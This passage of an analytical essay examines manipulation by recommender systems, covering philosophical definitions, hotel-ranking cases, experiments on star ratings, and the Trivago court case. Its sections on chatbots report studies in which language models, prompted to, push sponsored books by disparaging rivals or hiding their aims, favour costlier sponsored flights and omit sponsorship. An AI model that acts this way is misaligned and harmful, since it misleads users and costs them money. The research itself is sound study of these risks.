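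Such definitions are too broad. Pepp and colleagues imagine Jane, who has avoided cracks in the pavement since she learned a rhyme about them as a child. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, becomes anxious and steps around it. They also imagine Daniel, who has recently left a relationship built on heavy drinking. In a shop he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly wants to buy alcohol. Jane and Daniel both fall short of ideals in the way Barnhill describes, but it would be absurd to say that the mud or the stranger manipulated them.

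Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that a feature or piece of behaviour is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in the relevant way. The mud would have looked like a crack even if nobody had ever been afraid of cracks. But Joan gives extravagant presents partly because they make neglectful relatives feel guilty, and Facebook's advertising system shows someone a particular advertisement partly because she is likely to click on it. Pepp and colleagues conclude that Facebook's system, like YouTube's recommender system, could itself be a manipulator and not just a tool of the people who built it.

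The condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient. An accurate recommender system also puts a hotel first because the user is likely to choose it, and she has no complaint if it suits her. To call a ranking manipulative, we must also show that it made her choose badly by some standard, and people will disagree about the standard. For example, someone who picks a hotel for its striking photograph may be choosing badly, or she may just like striking hotels.

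Pepp and colleagues are partly proposing a new way to use the word "manipulation". They doubt that everyone shares a single concept of it, and they ask which concept would be most useful. One that does not require intentions would let lawmakers regulate software for its effects on people without proof of what anyone intended. It would also direct attention to influences that recur, rather than to chance events such as streaks of mud, which there is little point in trying to prevent. They also consider a more cautious view, that calling a machine manipulative is loose talk, like saying that a washing machine has decided to play pranks. Such talk can still be useful if it leads people to ask who is responsible for the harm.

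Baron argues against Wood that it is more natural to say that advertisers manipulate people than that advertising does. The same argument applies to recommender systems, and it is convincing when a manager chose the design. It is less convincing when thousands of people each changed a small part of the system and none of them knows why it shows what it shows.

### Four ways to put the wrong hotel first

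To see where these views differ, suppose a hotel site ranks a traveller's second-best option first. This could be an honest error, made because the system has little data on people like her, and nobody knows its estimate is wrong. Or the error could be kept for profit, if an analyst finds that the system overrates hotels that pay high commission and the managers leave the error in place because correcting it would reduce revenue.

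The site could also develop learned steering. The company rewards the system only for sales, and by trial and error the system learns to show hurried travellers hotels with one room left, because those travellers then book without comparing. Nobody programmed this or has noticed it. Finally, a manager could set a payment weight by hand that adds commission to the score, without telling users.

The table gives the verdict that follows from each definition. Its autonomy view comes from Bonicalzi and colleagues, who ask whether a recommendation overrides what the user wants or how she reasons.

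| Cause | Hidden influence view | Careless influence view | Autonomy view | Pepp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, if the company was trying to show users what suits them | Not manipulation, though she chooses on a false belief | Not manipulation |
| Error kept for profit | Manipulation, once managers know and mean users not to | Manipulation | Violates her right to make an informed decision | Manipulation, if it makes her choose badly |
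| Learned steering | Not manipulation, because nobody intends it | Manipulation by the company | A threat to her autonomy, whoever intended it | Manipulation by the software itself |
| Payment weight set by hand | Manipulation, if the manager means it to go unnoticed | Manipulation | Violates her right to make an informed decision | Manipulation, if it makes her choose badly |

An honest error in prediction need not count as manipulation on any of the four views. On Klenk's view, however, a company that adopted the system only because it generates sales acts manipulatively whether or not the prediction is correct.

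Managers who keep a prediction error for profit begin to impose a hidden influence when they decide to keep it and say nothing. From then on, the inaccurate prediction differs from a skewed ranking only in its origin. Defenders of the hidden influence view might hesitate over this case because the managers did not create the error. But a grocer who discovers that his scales read too heavy is cheating if he goes on using them, even though he did nothing wrong while he believed they were accurate.

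Under Noggle's stricter requirement, even the payment weight might not count as manipulation. The manager wants commission, and he may regard the users' false belief about the list as a side effect that he neither needs nor wants. The requirement then seems too lenient, because the weight earns more commission as long as users trust the list.

A more realistic case falls between the honest error and the one kept for profit. Suppose the site's engineers look for a fault whenever sales drop. They will find the errors that lose money but seldom notice the ones that make money. After a few years, the remaining errors favour profitable hotels, although nobody decided that they should. On the hidden influence view, this is still not manipulation. Pepp and colleagues can count it as manipulation, since the errors persist because of how they influence people. Klenk could object to how the company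 looks for faults, because it checks whether the list produces sales and not whether it helps people choose.

The views disagree most about learned steering. Susser and colleagues could call it a manipulative practice, since a reasonable person would expect a system rewarded only for sales to find ways of pressuring buyers. But their definition requires intention, and expecting a result is not the same as intending it. On the careless influence view, the company manipulates, because it chose the reward for its results and did not care how the system would achieve them. The software is not careless, because only something that could care about reasons can be at fault for not caring. Pepp and colleagues make a similar point about Baron's "insufficient concern": a rock has no concern for anyone, but its concern is not insufficient, because none is required of it. On their own account, the software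 manipulates, because it shows the last room precisely when doing so hurries someone into booking.

### Whom honest errors hurt

Even unintentional errors can affect some users much more than others. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a benevolent recommender system, which has no business goal and tries only to give users what they prefer. Most users prefer one kind of content, and a minority, say 10%, prefers another. Users gain 1 if they get the kind they prefer and 0 otherwise. The system sees only a noisy signal of each user's preference, such as her clicks, and recommends whichever kind she is more likely to prefer.

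If the signal is pure noise, the system's best guess is that everyone belongs to the majority, so the minority never gets what it wants. Haupt also considers signals that carry some information. Suppose that they cluster around 0 for minority users and around 1 for majority users, with normally distributed errors. The system should then recommend minority content only if the signal is below

1/2 + κ² ln(α / (1 − α))

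where α is the minority's share of users and κ is the standard deviation of the errors. Without errors, the cut-off is halfway between the groups. The logarithm is negative because α is less than half, so the cut-off falls as errors grow. In other words, the noisier the signal, the more evidence the system needs before it treats someone as an exception.

When 10% of users are in the minority, they get what they prefer about 93% of the time if κ is 0.25, 46% if κ is 0.5, and 4% if κ is 1. Majority users get what they prefer at least 98% of the time in all three cases.

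Haupt calls errors symmetric if the system misreads both groups in the same way, as it does here. He proves that the minority's content then never makes up a larger share of recommendations than the minority does of users. So when there are errors, a user from a 10% minority is at least nine times as likely as a majority user to get the wrong content.

Asymmetric errors can have the opposite effect. In the extreme case, all minority users give the same signal, and so does an equal number of majority users. The system can then show minority content to all of them, which is 20% of users. Every minority user gets the content she wants, but one in nine majority users is shown minority content instead of what they want. Haupt proves that the share of users shown minority content can never exceed twice the minority's share of users.

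The model is purely theoretical and assumes that there are only two kinds of taste and that the system has exact information about how noisy its data are. But it shows that a system can appear to favour some options even though nobody has paid for them. Symmetric errors add to the advantage of hotels that most people like, which makes it even easier for an investigator to mistake popularity for skew.

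### An error that corrected itself the wrong way

Errors can also last because the system never gathers the evidence that would correct them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, believe that a campaign against late-night viewing uncovered such an error on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a randomly chosen 10% of its users, until each user had received one reminder. The study compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

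About 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the second. During the campaign, the first group used the app 2.18% more than the second overall and 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. Their late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. They did not spend more time on live streams, which the boosted ranking did not affect.

Luo and colleagues think the system had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it rarely had a chance to learn that they would watch. In their model, changing the recommendations is costly, so the platform does it only when new evidence moves its estimate far enough. Suppose a user's real interest is 0.6, the system's estimate is 0.3, and the estimate has to move by more than 0.1 before the recommendations change. If ordinary viewing closes a fifth of the gap, the estimate moves by 0.06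 and the recommendations stay the same. If the campaign closes half of it, the estimate moves by 0.15, and the user keeps getting more celebrity videos after the campaign ends.

The random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the extra viewing, but the explanation is less certain because nobody observed the mistaken estimates. The best evidence for it is that recommendations shifted towards categories popular with fans of celebrity videos. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games in users' recommendations was 3.9% larger in the first group than in the second. But the share of celebrity videos was only 0.6% larger, which is surprising if the system had just detected an unmet demand for them. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, but the differences they found between groups are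 not statistically significant. The shift may also have happened because people who stay up later see a different mix of videos.

If the explanation is right, the system got better at predicting what people would watch at two in the morning, and they lost sleep. Luo and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off. Correcting an inaccurate prediction helps users only if the system is predicting what is good for them.

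### Manipulation, harm and blame

Whether someone was manipulated, whether she was harmed and who is to blame are separate questions. The minority users in Haupt's model are harmed, because they often get content they don't want, but nobody has manipulated them. Whether the platform is to blame depends on whether it could have learned their tastes better with reasonable effort. In the A, B, C example, using an undisclosed payment weight too small to displace A is manipulative but does not harm the user.

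In his own chapter of the collection, Klenk also separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated. He proposes that people's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. It doesn't matter who or what caused the injustice, so Othello would be just as manipulated if Iago were a robot. But the injustice has to be essential to the explanation. In an example Klenk takes from the philosopher David Enoch, kidnappers hold a woman in a cellar with a piano, and she comes to love playing it. Her captivity is unjust and led to her love of music, but nobody would say she was manipulated into it.

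On this account, a traveller who books the wrong hotel because of an honest error has not been manipulated, since a mistake made despite reasonable care is no injustice. If the managers knew about the error, she probably has been manipulated, because they owed her the list they claimed to provide. Steering that the software learned can also manipulate her if hurrying her into a booking wrongs her, even if the software has no attitudes and the managers didn't know about it. The dispute is then about what the company owed her rather than what anyone had in mind.

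Somebody may still be to blame when nobody intended the result. Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt (2022), in *Online manipulation and agential risk*, argue that manipulation by systems built to maximise engagement emerges from the behaviour of many people and cannot be traced to any one person's intentions. But they think it misleading to hold the technology responsible, because it intends nothing and would only be a scapegoat. Pepp and colleagues can accept this, since a company can withdraw manipulative software as it would close a dangerous staircase, and then ask who should have inspected it. When a system learns to steer users, the people who chose its reward and never checked the effects are at fault for carelessness, even if they manipulated nobody.

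The sleep campaign shows that whether a company is manipulating people can depend on what it already knows. Viewers could see what the reminders were for, and the platform had no obvious reason to expect that they would keep people awake, so it is hard to accuse it of manipulation the first time. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could run similar campaigns on purpose to discover what users would like to watch, though they recognise that this conflicts with protecting users' well-being. A platform that told people to go to bed in order to find out what would keep them up would be manipulating them on both the hidden influence and the careless influence view, even with the same videos.

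## Whether users follow skewed recommendations, and whether disclosure protects them

All these cases depend on people acting on what a recommender system shows them. If people mostly ignored recommendations, paid rankings would be a minor nuisance. They would also seldom count as manipulation on the hidden influence view, which requires that an influence affect a decision. That view also suggests telling users about the influence as a remedy. Experiments have tested whether people follow skewed recommendations and whether a label stops them from doing so.

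### What altered star ratings do

In an early series of experiments, researchers changed the star ratings that recommender systems show to predict how much someone will like an item. For *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang had people watch television programmes in a laboratory and rate them straight afterwards. The viewers' ratings moved towards the prediction they had seen. A later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), reports that changing the displayed rating by one star, on a scale of one to five, moved people's ratings by about 0.35 stars on average. The same team found similar effects with films, songs and jokes.

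Psychologists call a related effect anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who first had to say whether it was above or below a low figure guessed lower than those given a high one. But those people were guessing at a fact they did not know, whereas the viewers had just watched the programme. The effect on the viewers also depended on how reliable they thought the system was, so it was not simply anchoring. They seem to have treated the prediction as evidence about their own taste.

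A rating given in a laboratory costs nothing, so the team next asked people to name a price. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) describes three experiments with digital songs, and the researchers summarised the results in an article for MIT Sloan Management Review (2018). The participants were 169 students. In one experiment the stars were random, though the students believed that a system had worked them out from their preferences, and each extra star raised the price they offered by 12–17%. In another, the researchers took real predictions and shifted them by up to 1.5 stars, and each added star raised the price by 10–13%. In the last, the students had to listen to a sample of every song before naming a price, and a random extra star was still worth 8–12%. Someone who would have offered 50 cents for a song shown with three stars would have offered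 about 55 for the same song with four, having just heard it. (The 2022 review gives a higher figure, almost 20% per star.)

These experiments do not separate the effects of skew from those of honest error, because people respond to a wrong number the same way whatever caused the error. Even the best systems in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, were off by about 0.8 stars on average. If a viewer's own rating shifts by 0.35 stars for each star of error in the prediction, an error of that size would shift it by nearly 0.3 stars.

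Ratings influenced by a skewed prediction go back into the system as data. Suppose a viewer would give a film three stars on her own, but the system shows her a prediction of four, which leads her to rate it 3.35. The prediction then looks wrong by 0.65 stars instead of 1, and the system uses her altered rating to make its next predictions. A platform that inflated its predictions on purpose would therefore also hide some of the inflation from anyone comparing them with users' ratings.

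*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) compared seven ways of displaying a rating and found that graphical displays biased people less than numbers did, but no display removed the bias. The 2022 review also reports tests of lists that presented items as a person's top recommendations. People's judgements shifted as before when the list showed predicted ratings, but Adomavicius and colleagues found no discernible shift when it didn't. So a hotel site that moves a hotel up its list may change what travellers book without changing how much they enjoy their stay. How long the effect of a displayed rating lasts is largely unknown.

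### A bookshop with a persuasive assistant

Unlike a star rating, a chatbot can give users arguments for choosing a product. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw and treated them as sponsored.

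Some participants used an ordinary search page, which showed ten results at a time with two sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot built on one of five large language models. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got five books, one of them sponsored. In the "chat placement" condition, the sponsored book came first but kept its neutral catalogue description. In the other three chat conditions, the researchers instructed the model to steer people towards sponsored books. In one of these, they also added a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, and in another they told the model to hide what it was doing.

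After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar, and they said whether they had noticed any bias and which books it had favoured. The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let participants choose again between the book and the dollar.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
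|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so putting sponsored books at the top of a search page had little or no effect. The skew was mild, though, so this result doesn't show that paid rankings are harmless in general. The sponsored books moved up only within a page of ten, and readers could easily look at the other eight. The boosts that the Danish competition authority studied were associated with far bigger jumps.

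Persuasion by the chatbot had a much larger effect, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models. They looked for eleven persuasive strategies in the chatbots' descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books. In the plain persuasion condition, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books, and appeals to the reader's stated tastes were 65 points more common. Outright false claims were rare. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

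People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the other books or described them in a few flat words. These tactics predicted the choice better than praise did, which suggests that the chatbots persuaded people partly by making the other books sound less appealing. But the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this is a correlation, and some people may have been both easier to persuade and more likely to prompt such tactics.

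Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as favoured that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero, and these zeros account for most of the low scores. In the plain persuasion condition, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but those who did were right about 80% of the books they named. People in the labelled condition may therefore have scored low even though they saw that a book was sponsored, because they did not conclude that the chatbot's advice was biased.

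### What the book choices leave open

The experiment shows that chatbots can redirect choices, but it does not show that readers ended up with worse books. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants kept their book instead of taking a dollar, with no significant differences between conditions. Most took the dollar even though the catalogue's average price was $7.40, and in a pilot almost everybody preferred two dollars to a book. Salvi and colleagues take the lack of significant differences as a sign that the models produced genuine conviction. The test is too coarse to support that conclusion, because it measures only whether someone preferred the book to a dollar. Someone whom the chatbot had moved from a book she valued at $1.80 to one she valued at $1.10 would have kept either book.

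The experiment also differs from a real market because the sponsored books were chosen at random. On average, a random book should suit a reader as well as the other books the search found, though less well than the one she would have picked herself. Real sponsors might be sellers whose products need promotion, in which case users would lose more, or they might pay to reach the people most likely to enjoy their products. Salvi and colleagues expect that matching sponsors to users would make persuasion even stronger.

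The experiment also lacked a chatbot that promoted the reader's best match as enthusiastically as the other chatbot promoted the sponsor's book. The chat placement condition used neutral descriptions, so part of the gap between 26.8% and 61.2% may be due to enthusiasm rather than bias. People often take a bookseller's advice when the bookseller has a clear favourite, and there is nothing wrong with that. A fair estimate of what sponsorship adds would compare two equally enthusiastic chatbots.

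Schleef (2026) measured value more directly by finding out people's preferences before giving them personalised recommendations. Participants chose options with a higher expected value when the algorithm served only them than when it was biased. Following a skewed recommendation can therefore leave people worse off, a loss the book experiment was not designed to detect.

### Why the labels did so little

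The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference of 5.7 points that was not statistically significant. Based on the standard errors that Salvi and colleagues report, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. They also recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even a fall of 12 points would have left nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the rate under search placement.

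This seems to be a problem for the hidden influence view. If manipulation must be hidden, the labeled promotion no longer counted as manipulation, yet the chatbots were almost as effective as before. The labels also showed readers exactly which books the chatbot was promoting, which general notices about paid rankings don't do.

Defenders of the view can reply that the method was still hidden. Readers knew which books the chatbot was promoting and could discount its praise for them, but they were much less likely to realise that it was also disparaging the others. The tactics that best predicted success were in the descriptions of the unsponsored books, which carried no label. A cautious reader who skipped everything marked "Sponsored" would have had no reason to distrust the short, flat description of another book, or perhaps a warning about its slow plot. Some chatbots also presented sponsorship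 as a sign of quality.

This is a good reply, and it fits Susser and colleagues' doubts about general notices. But it could be used to defend the view against any result. People never know every detail of what influences them, so whenever a label fails, a defender can point to something it left out. Susser and colleagues' answer to Sunstein, that people can rely on reasonable assumptions, does not settle the matter, because it is unclear what a reader should assume about a chatbot that openly promotes certain books. Shoppers expect a salesman on commission to be lukewarm about models that earn him nothing, but they may not yet expect the same of software that has just asked, with apparent interest, what they like to read.

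An experiment could narrow the dispute by putting a note beside each unsponsored book saying that the assistant had been told to favour rival books and may have undersold this one, or by showing the original catalogue description next to the chatbot's. If sponsored choices then fell to the level seen with chat placement, that would support the view that hidden methods had caused the extra sponsored choices. If they stayed above 50%, defenders would have to say that the influence had become open and was no longer manipulation, however well it worked.

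Concealment made the chatbots less effective, too, even though opacity is one of Jongepier and Klenk's aggravating factors. When the researchers told the models to hide their intentions, the models toned down their tactics, and the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. Concealment did make the influence harder to contest, since detection accuracy fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. A company that feared complaints more than it wanted sales might still choose concealment.

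On the careless influence view, a company acts manipulatively if, to make money, it tells its chatbot to promote a book whether or not the reader has any reason to want it. Labelling the recommendation as sponsored makes no difference. The chatbots were given such an instruction, and because sponsorship was random, it was unconnected to readers' reasons. The chatbots did sometimes mention real reasons, for example by linking a book to an author the reader had said she loved. On Klenk's account that is a by-product, since the chatbot would have made the best case it could for whichever book the software had picked.

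But this makes the view less useful for judging disclosure, because it doesn't distinguish between the labelled chatbot and the concealed one, which most people would think worse. Klenk can agree that the concealed one is worse, but he would need another principle to explain why, such as a duty not to mislead people about what an assistant is for.

### Did people stand by their choices?

The debriefing comes close to the test that autonomy views suggest, which is whether people still endorse a choice once they know how they came to make it. About 35% of participants had initially kept their book, so a fall of five points means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. If only people with sponsored books changed their minds, and participants had kept sponsored and other books equally often, the proportion among those who had kept a sponsored book in the plain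 persuasion condition would be nearer one in four. Either way, most people who had kept their book still wanted it after the debriefing.

This is weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks, because participants could swap the book for a dollar but not for another of the books they had seen. A participant might well have thought the book was worth more than a dollar even if she now suspected that she would have preferred one of the others. The debriefing also did not undo the persuasion. The chatbot had already told participants, over several messages, why they would love one book and might find another slow. In the experiments with star ratings, an extra star raised what students would pay for a song they had just listened to, which suggests that such impressions can survive direct experience. A better test would let people choose again from the same books with neutral descriptions.

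People's decisions to give up their books may also be weak evidence that the books didn't suit them. In the labelled condition, the share of people keeping their book fell by 5.0 points after the debriefing, the same as without labels, although these participants already knew that some books were promoted. Salvi and colleagues think the debriefing told them much more than the labels had. It also presented the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation, and some people may have returned a book they wanted because they were annoyed. Such returns would still suggest that they objected to how they had been steered, which is the concern of the right that Bonicalzi and colleagues describe.

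### Models that receive only a hint

Salvi and colleagues told their models to persuade, but *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models a softer instruction. Each model played a booking assistant and was told that its company earned commission from certain airlines and would like it to favour their flights, though the wording left the decision to the model. It then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

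Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended it to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Newer models have since replaced these, so today's rates may differ.

To see what the models were weighing, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the customer's wealth and fitted this formula:

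log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × (commission in dollars)

α measures how likely a model is to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of the amounts involved, β how much that likelihood falls when the extra cost would hurt the customer, and γ how much the size of the commission affects the recommendation. The formula resembles a platform's ranking score that adds payment to how well an item suits the user, except that nobody set these weights by hand. Most models had a fairly high α and took some account of the customer's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. They seem to have been influenced more by a hint from the company deploying them than by how much it would earn. *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) also links sponsorship bias to the role a model is assigned.

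Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest did not always work. When Wu and colleagues did so, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. A manager who wrote such an instruction without checking the result might sincerely believe that the assistant served its customers.

Models also often failed to disclose sponsorship. In another test, the customer asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they omitted the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, but omitted the price only 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which had one of the lowest rates of recommending the expensive flight, almost never disclosed sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights. Users would also be unlikely to notice a general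 drop in quality, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to include advertisements in its answers lowered its scores on certain standard tests by only about 2%.

Adding a short request to a question may protect users better than a disclosure label does. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a partial replication of Wu and colleagues' work, tested several such requests, including one for a table of the options. In ten open-source models, the most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, and in two OpenAI models it cut them to zero. A table gives each option the same space, so a model cannot easily neglect the unsponsored ones. This works well for flights that differ mainly in price, but it would help less with novels, because what matters about a novel doesn't fit in a column. It also helps only people who think to ask.

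### Advertising in assistants today

Companies were adding advertisements to their assistants while this research was under way. In May 2025, Google extended them to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026 and, according to *Just Ask for a Table*, was reportedly earning about $100 million a year from them within six weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising in ChatGPT a "last resort". In August 2026, OpenAI extended the advertisements to 31 European markets.

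In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) examined what AI systems tell consumers in this position. They took 117 questions about products that people had asked chatbots, such as which phone has the best camera, and asked each question three times from the Netherlands in September 2026. Among answers that named a product, ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79%, with phrases such as "my pick right now is", Google's Gemini in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT called a product the best in 73% of these answers, Gemini in 43% and AI Overviews in 48%.

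The audit shows how far ChatGPT presents itself as an adviser, though it did not test whether advertisers had influenced any of these answers. That presentation affects what users may reasonably believe. A list of phones with an advertisement beside it looks commercial, but "my pick" sounds like a friend's recommendation, and people who hear it that way will assume that nobody has paid for it.

The difference between an advertisement next to the answer and payment that shapes the answer therefore matters on all the views. In the book experiment, putting sponsored books first with neutral descriptions influenced few readers, while letting sponsorship decide how the chatbot described each book influenced many. A "Sponsored" label can mark off an advertisement fairly well, but it is not obvious where to put one when payment has made the chatbot describe a competitor's product with less enthusiasm.

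Outsiders would find it hard to tell if payment had begun to affect the answers. The products that the assistants recommended often changed when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question, so a single suspicious answer proves little. Researchers often query models through developer interfaces, which is easier than using the public website, but the results can be very different. When asked the same question moments apart, the website and developer versions of ChatGPT shared on average only 12% of the source websites they displayed. An auditor looking for skew would have to ask the same questions many times on the public site and check whether products rise in the answers when their makers start to pay.

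## Whether paid and own-brand rankings leave users worse off

In the book experiment, sponsorship changed what readers chose, but nobody could say how much they lost, because people value novels differently. Losses are easier to measure when a site compares several prices for the same hotel, since most people want the lowest. An Australian court case revealed how Trivago, a hotel price comparison site, steered users toward particular offers and roughly what this cost them. Economists who studied how Amazon ranks its own brands found no comparable loss.

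### How Trivago chose the offer it highlighted

Trivago collects hotel room prices from booking sites such as Expedia and Booking.com, and sometimes from hotels. When users click on an offer, Trivago sends them to the seller's site to book. Its Australian website showed one offer for each hotel in large green type with a "View Deal" button. Three other offers appeared beside it in smaller type, and users could see the rest by clicking "More Deals". Trivago's television advertisements promised that users could easily find "the ideal hotel for the best price".

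Booking sites bid for clicks on Trivago and paid a fee for each one, whether or not the user booked. Trivago did not show offers whose bids fell below a minimum, and an algorithm chose which of the remaining offers to highlight. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020), Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia explained how the algorithm worked, relying on evidence from two computer scientists, Bajanov for the regulator (the ACCC) and Parkes for Trivago.

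The algorithm gave each offer a composite score and highlighted the highest-scoring offer. The most important inputs were the room price and the fee per click. The algorithm first multiplied the fee by a "priority modifier", which depended heavily on a score for the booking site's web page. Trivago had told booking sites that this score measured how good their pages were to use, but it did not prove this in court. The algorithm also used the hotel's position in the list, its past prices, how often people had clicked on it, and the highest and lowest prices and fees among the competing offers.

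Another input was "gain", an estimate of what Trivago would earn by showing an offer. It was the predicted chance of a click multiplied by the adjusted fee, so an offer with a 10% chance of a click and an adjusted fee of A$2 had a gain of 20 cents. The algorithm discarded offers whose gain was too low. It did not factor in whether an offer included breakfast or free cancellation.

The experts disagreed about how much the fee mattered. Bajanov trained a model to predict which offers the algorithm had highlighted in four cities on three dates. In this model, the fee had a relative importance of 53–59% and the room price 1% or less. Parkes tested how changing each input would change the highlighted offer, and put the price's importance at 46–60% and the fee's at 34–45%.

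Parkes compared the disagreement to renting a flat in an area where all the rents are similar. Natural light may seem to matter more than rent there only because nobody would visit a flat that cost much more than the others. He thought booking sites had to offer competitive prices, and the fee then acted as a tiebreaker. The judge did not choose between the two methods, because the fee was a very significant factor under both.

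The experts agreed that Trivago highlighted a more expensive offer over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. The table, calculated from their joint figures, shows how much more the highlighted offers cost.

| Highlighted offer compared with the cheapest | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Same price | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% dearer | 29.9% |
| 1–5% dearer | 16.2% |
| 5–10% dearer | 9.4% |
| 10–20% dearer | 8.6% |
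| More than 20% dearer | 2.7% |

In nearly half of the listings where the highlighted offer was more expensive, the price difference was 1% or less, so "tiebreaker" describes the fee fairly well. It describes the fee poorly in the roughly one listing in nine where the difference was more than 10%. When the highlighted offer was not the cheapest, it had a higher fee than the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time.

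Trivago's experts argued that the fee also helped users. Parkes looked at 85 listings from July and August 2019 in which the highlighted offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed. In 87% of these listings, the two offers differed in features such as free breakfast or free cancellation, and the statistically significant differences favoured the highlighted offer. He inferred that booking sites bid more for their better offers, because people who click on a good offer are more likely to book.

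The judge did not accept this inference. Neither expert had seen how booking sites decided what to bid, and a site might bid more because it made more money on each booking. Parkes had not estimated what the extra features were worth, so he could not show that they justified the higher price. Even if higher fees tended to accompany better offers, Trivago had advertised the best price, and users could not know that they were paying for something else.

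### What users overpaid

Between December 2016 and September 2019, Trivago's users clicked through to booking sites about 111 million times, and 93% of those clicks were on offers that Trivago highlighted. About 57 million were on a highlighted offer that was not the cheapest for that hotel. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's later judgment on the penalty, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022).

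Few people looked further. Slonim, an economist who gave evidence on consumer behaviour, explained that many people stop at the first acceptable option because searching takes time now, while any saving comes later. Trivago also made the highlighted offer look like a bargain by displaying a higher price in red above it, though the red price was sometimes for a better room.

Clicks on highlighted offers that were not the cheapest earned Trivago about A$92 million. If the same users had clicked on the cheapest offers, it would have earned A$53–58 million less. The figure is a range because booking sites sometimes tied for the cheapest price but paid different fees. The judgment shows that A$58 million was only the extra revenue from the more expensive offers, although the ACCC described it as all the fees from clicks on them. The more expensive offers brought in about A$1.70 per click, compared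 with roughly 65 to 70 cents for the cheapest.

The ACCC said users overpaid by about A$38 million. In the penalty case, it agreed with Trivago on an estimate of A$36,985,090, the difference between what users paid after clicking on more expensive highlighted offers and what the cheapest offers would have cost. Expedia's records suggested that customers later got back 18.94% of the value of their bookings through cancellations, so the judge reduced the estimated loss by that percentage, to about A$30 million.

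Only about 3% of clicks led to a booking. If that rate also held for more expensive highlighted offers, the A$37 million came from around 1.7 million bookings, or roughly A$22 each. Trivago could gain more than its users lost because booking sites paid it about a dollar extra for each of these clicks, while users lost money only on the few that led to a booking.

The judge inferred that nearly all of these users would have clicked on the cheapest offer if they had known that the highlighted one was more expensive. This seems reasonable for people who came to the site for the best price. But Trivago had no complete record of what each offer included, so the estimate may include users who paid extra for something they valued, such as breakfast or the right to cancel. The estimate could also be too low, since the judge noted that users might have suffered other harm that he had not counted.

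Trivago argued that it had gained little, because its profit margin of 3.25% in Australia implied a profit of about A$1.7 million on the extra A$53 million in revenue. The judge replied that Trivago had spent about three-quarters of its revenue on advertising, which brought more people to the site. The extra revenue therefore benefited the company even though little of it remained as profit.

The ACCC asked for a penalty of at least A$90 million, and Trivago proposed no more than A$15 million, half the estimated loss to users. The judge set it at A$44.7 million. Trivago had to pay the money to the government, and there was no evidence that it had compensated any users. It had already lost its appeal against the original decision in November 2020, when three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020) called Justice Moshinsky's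 conclusion "substantially correct".

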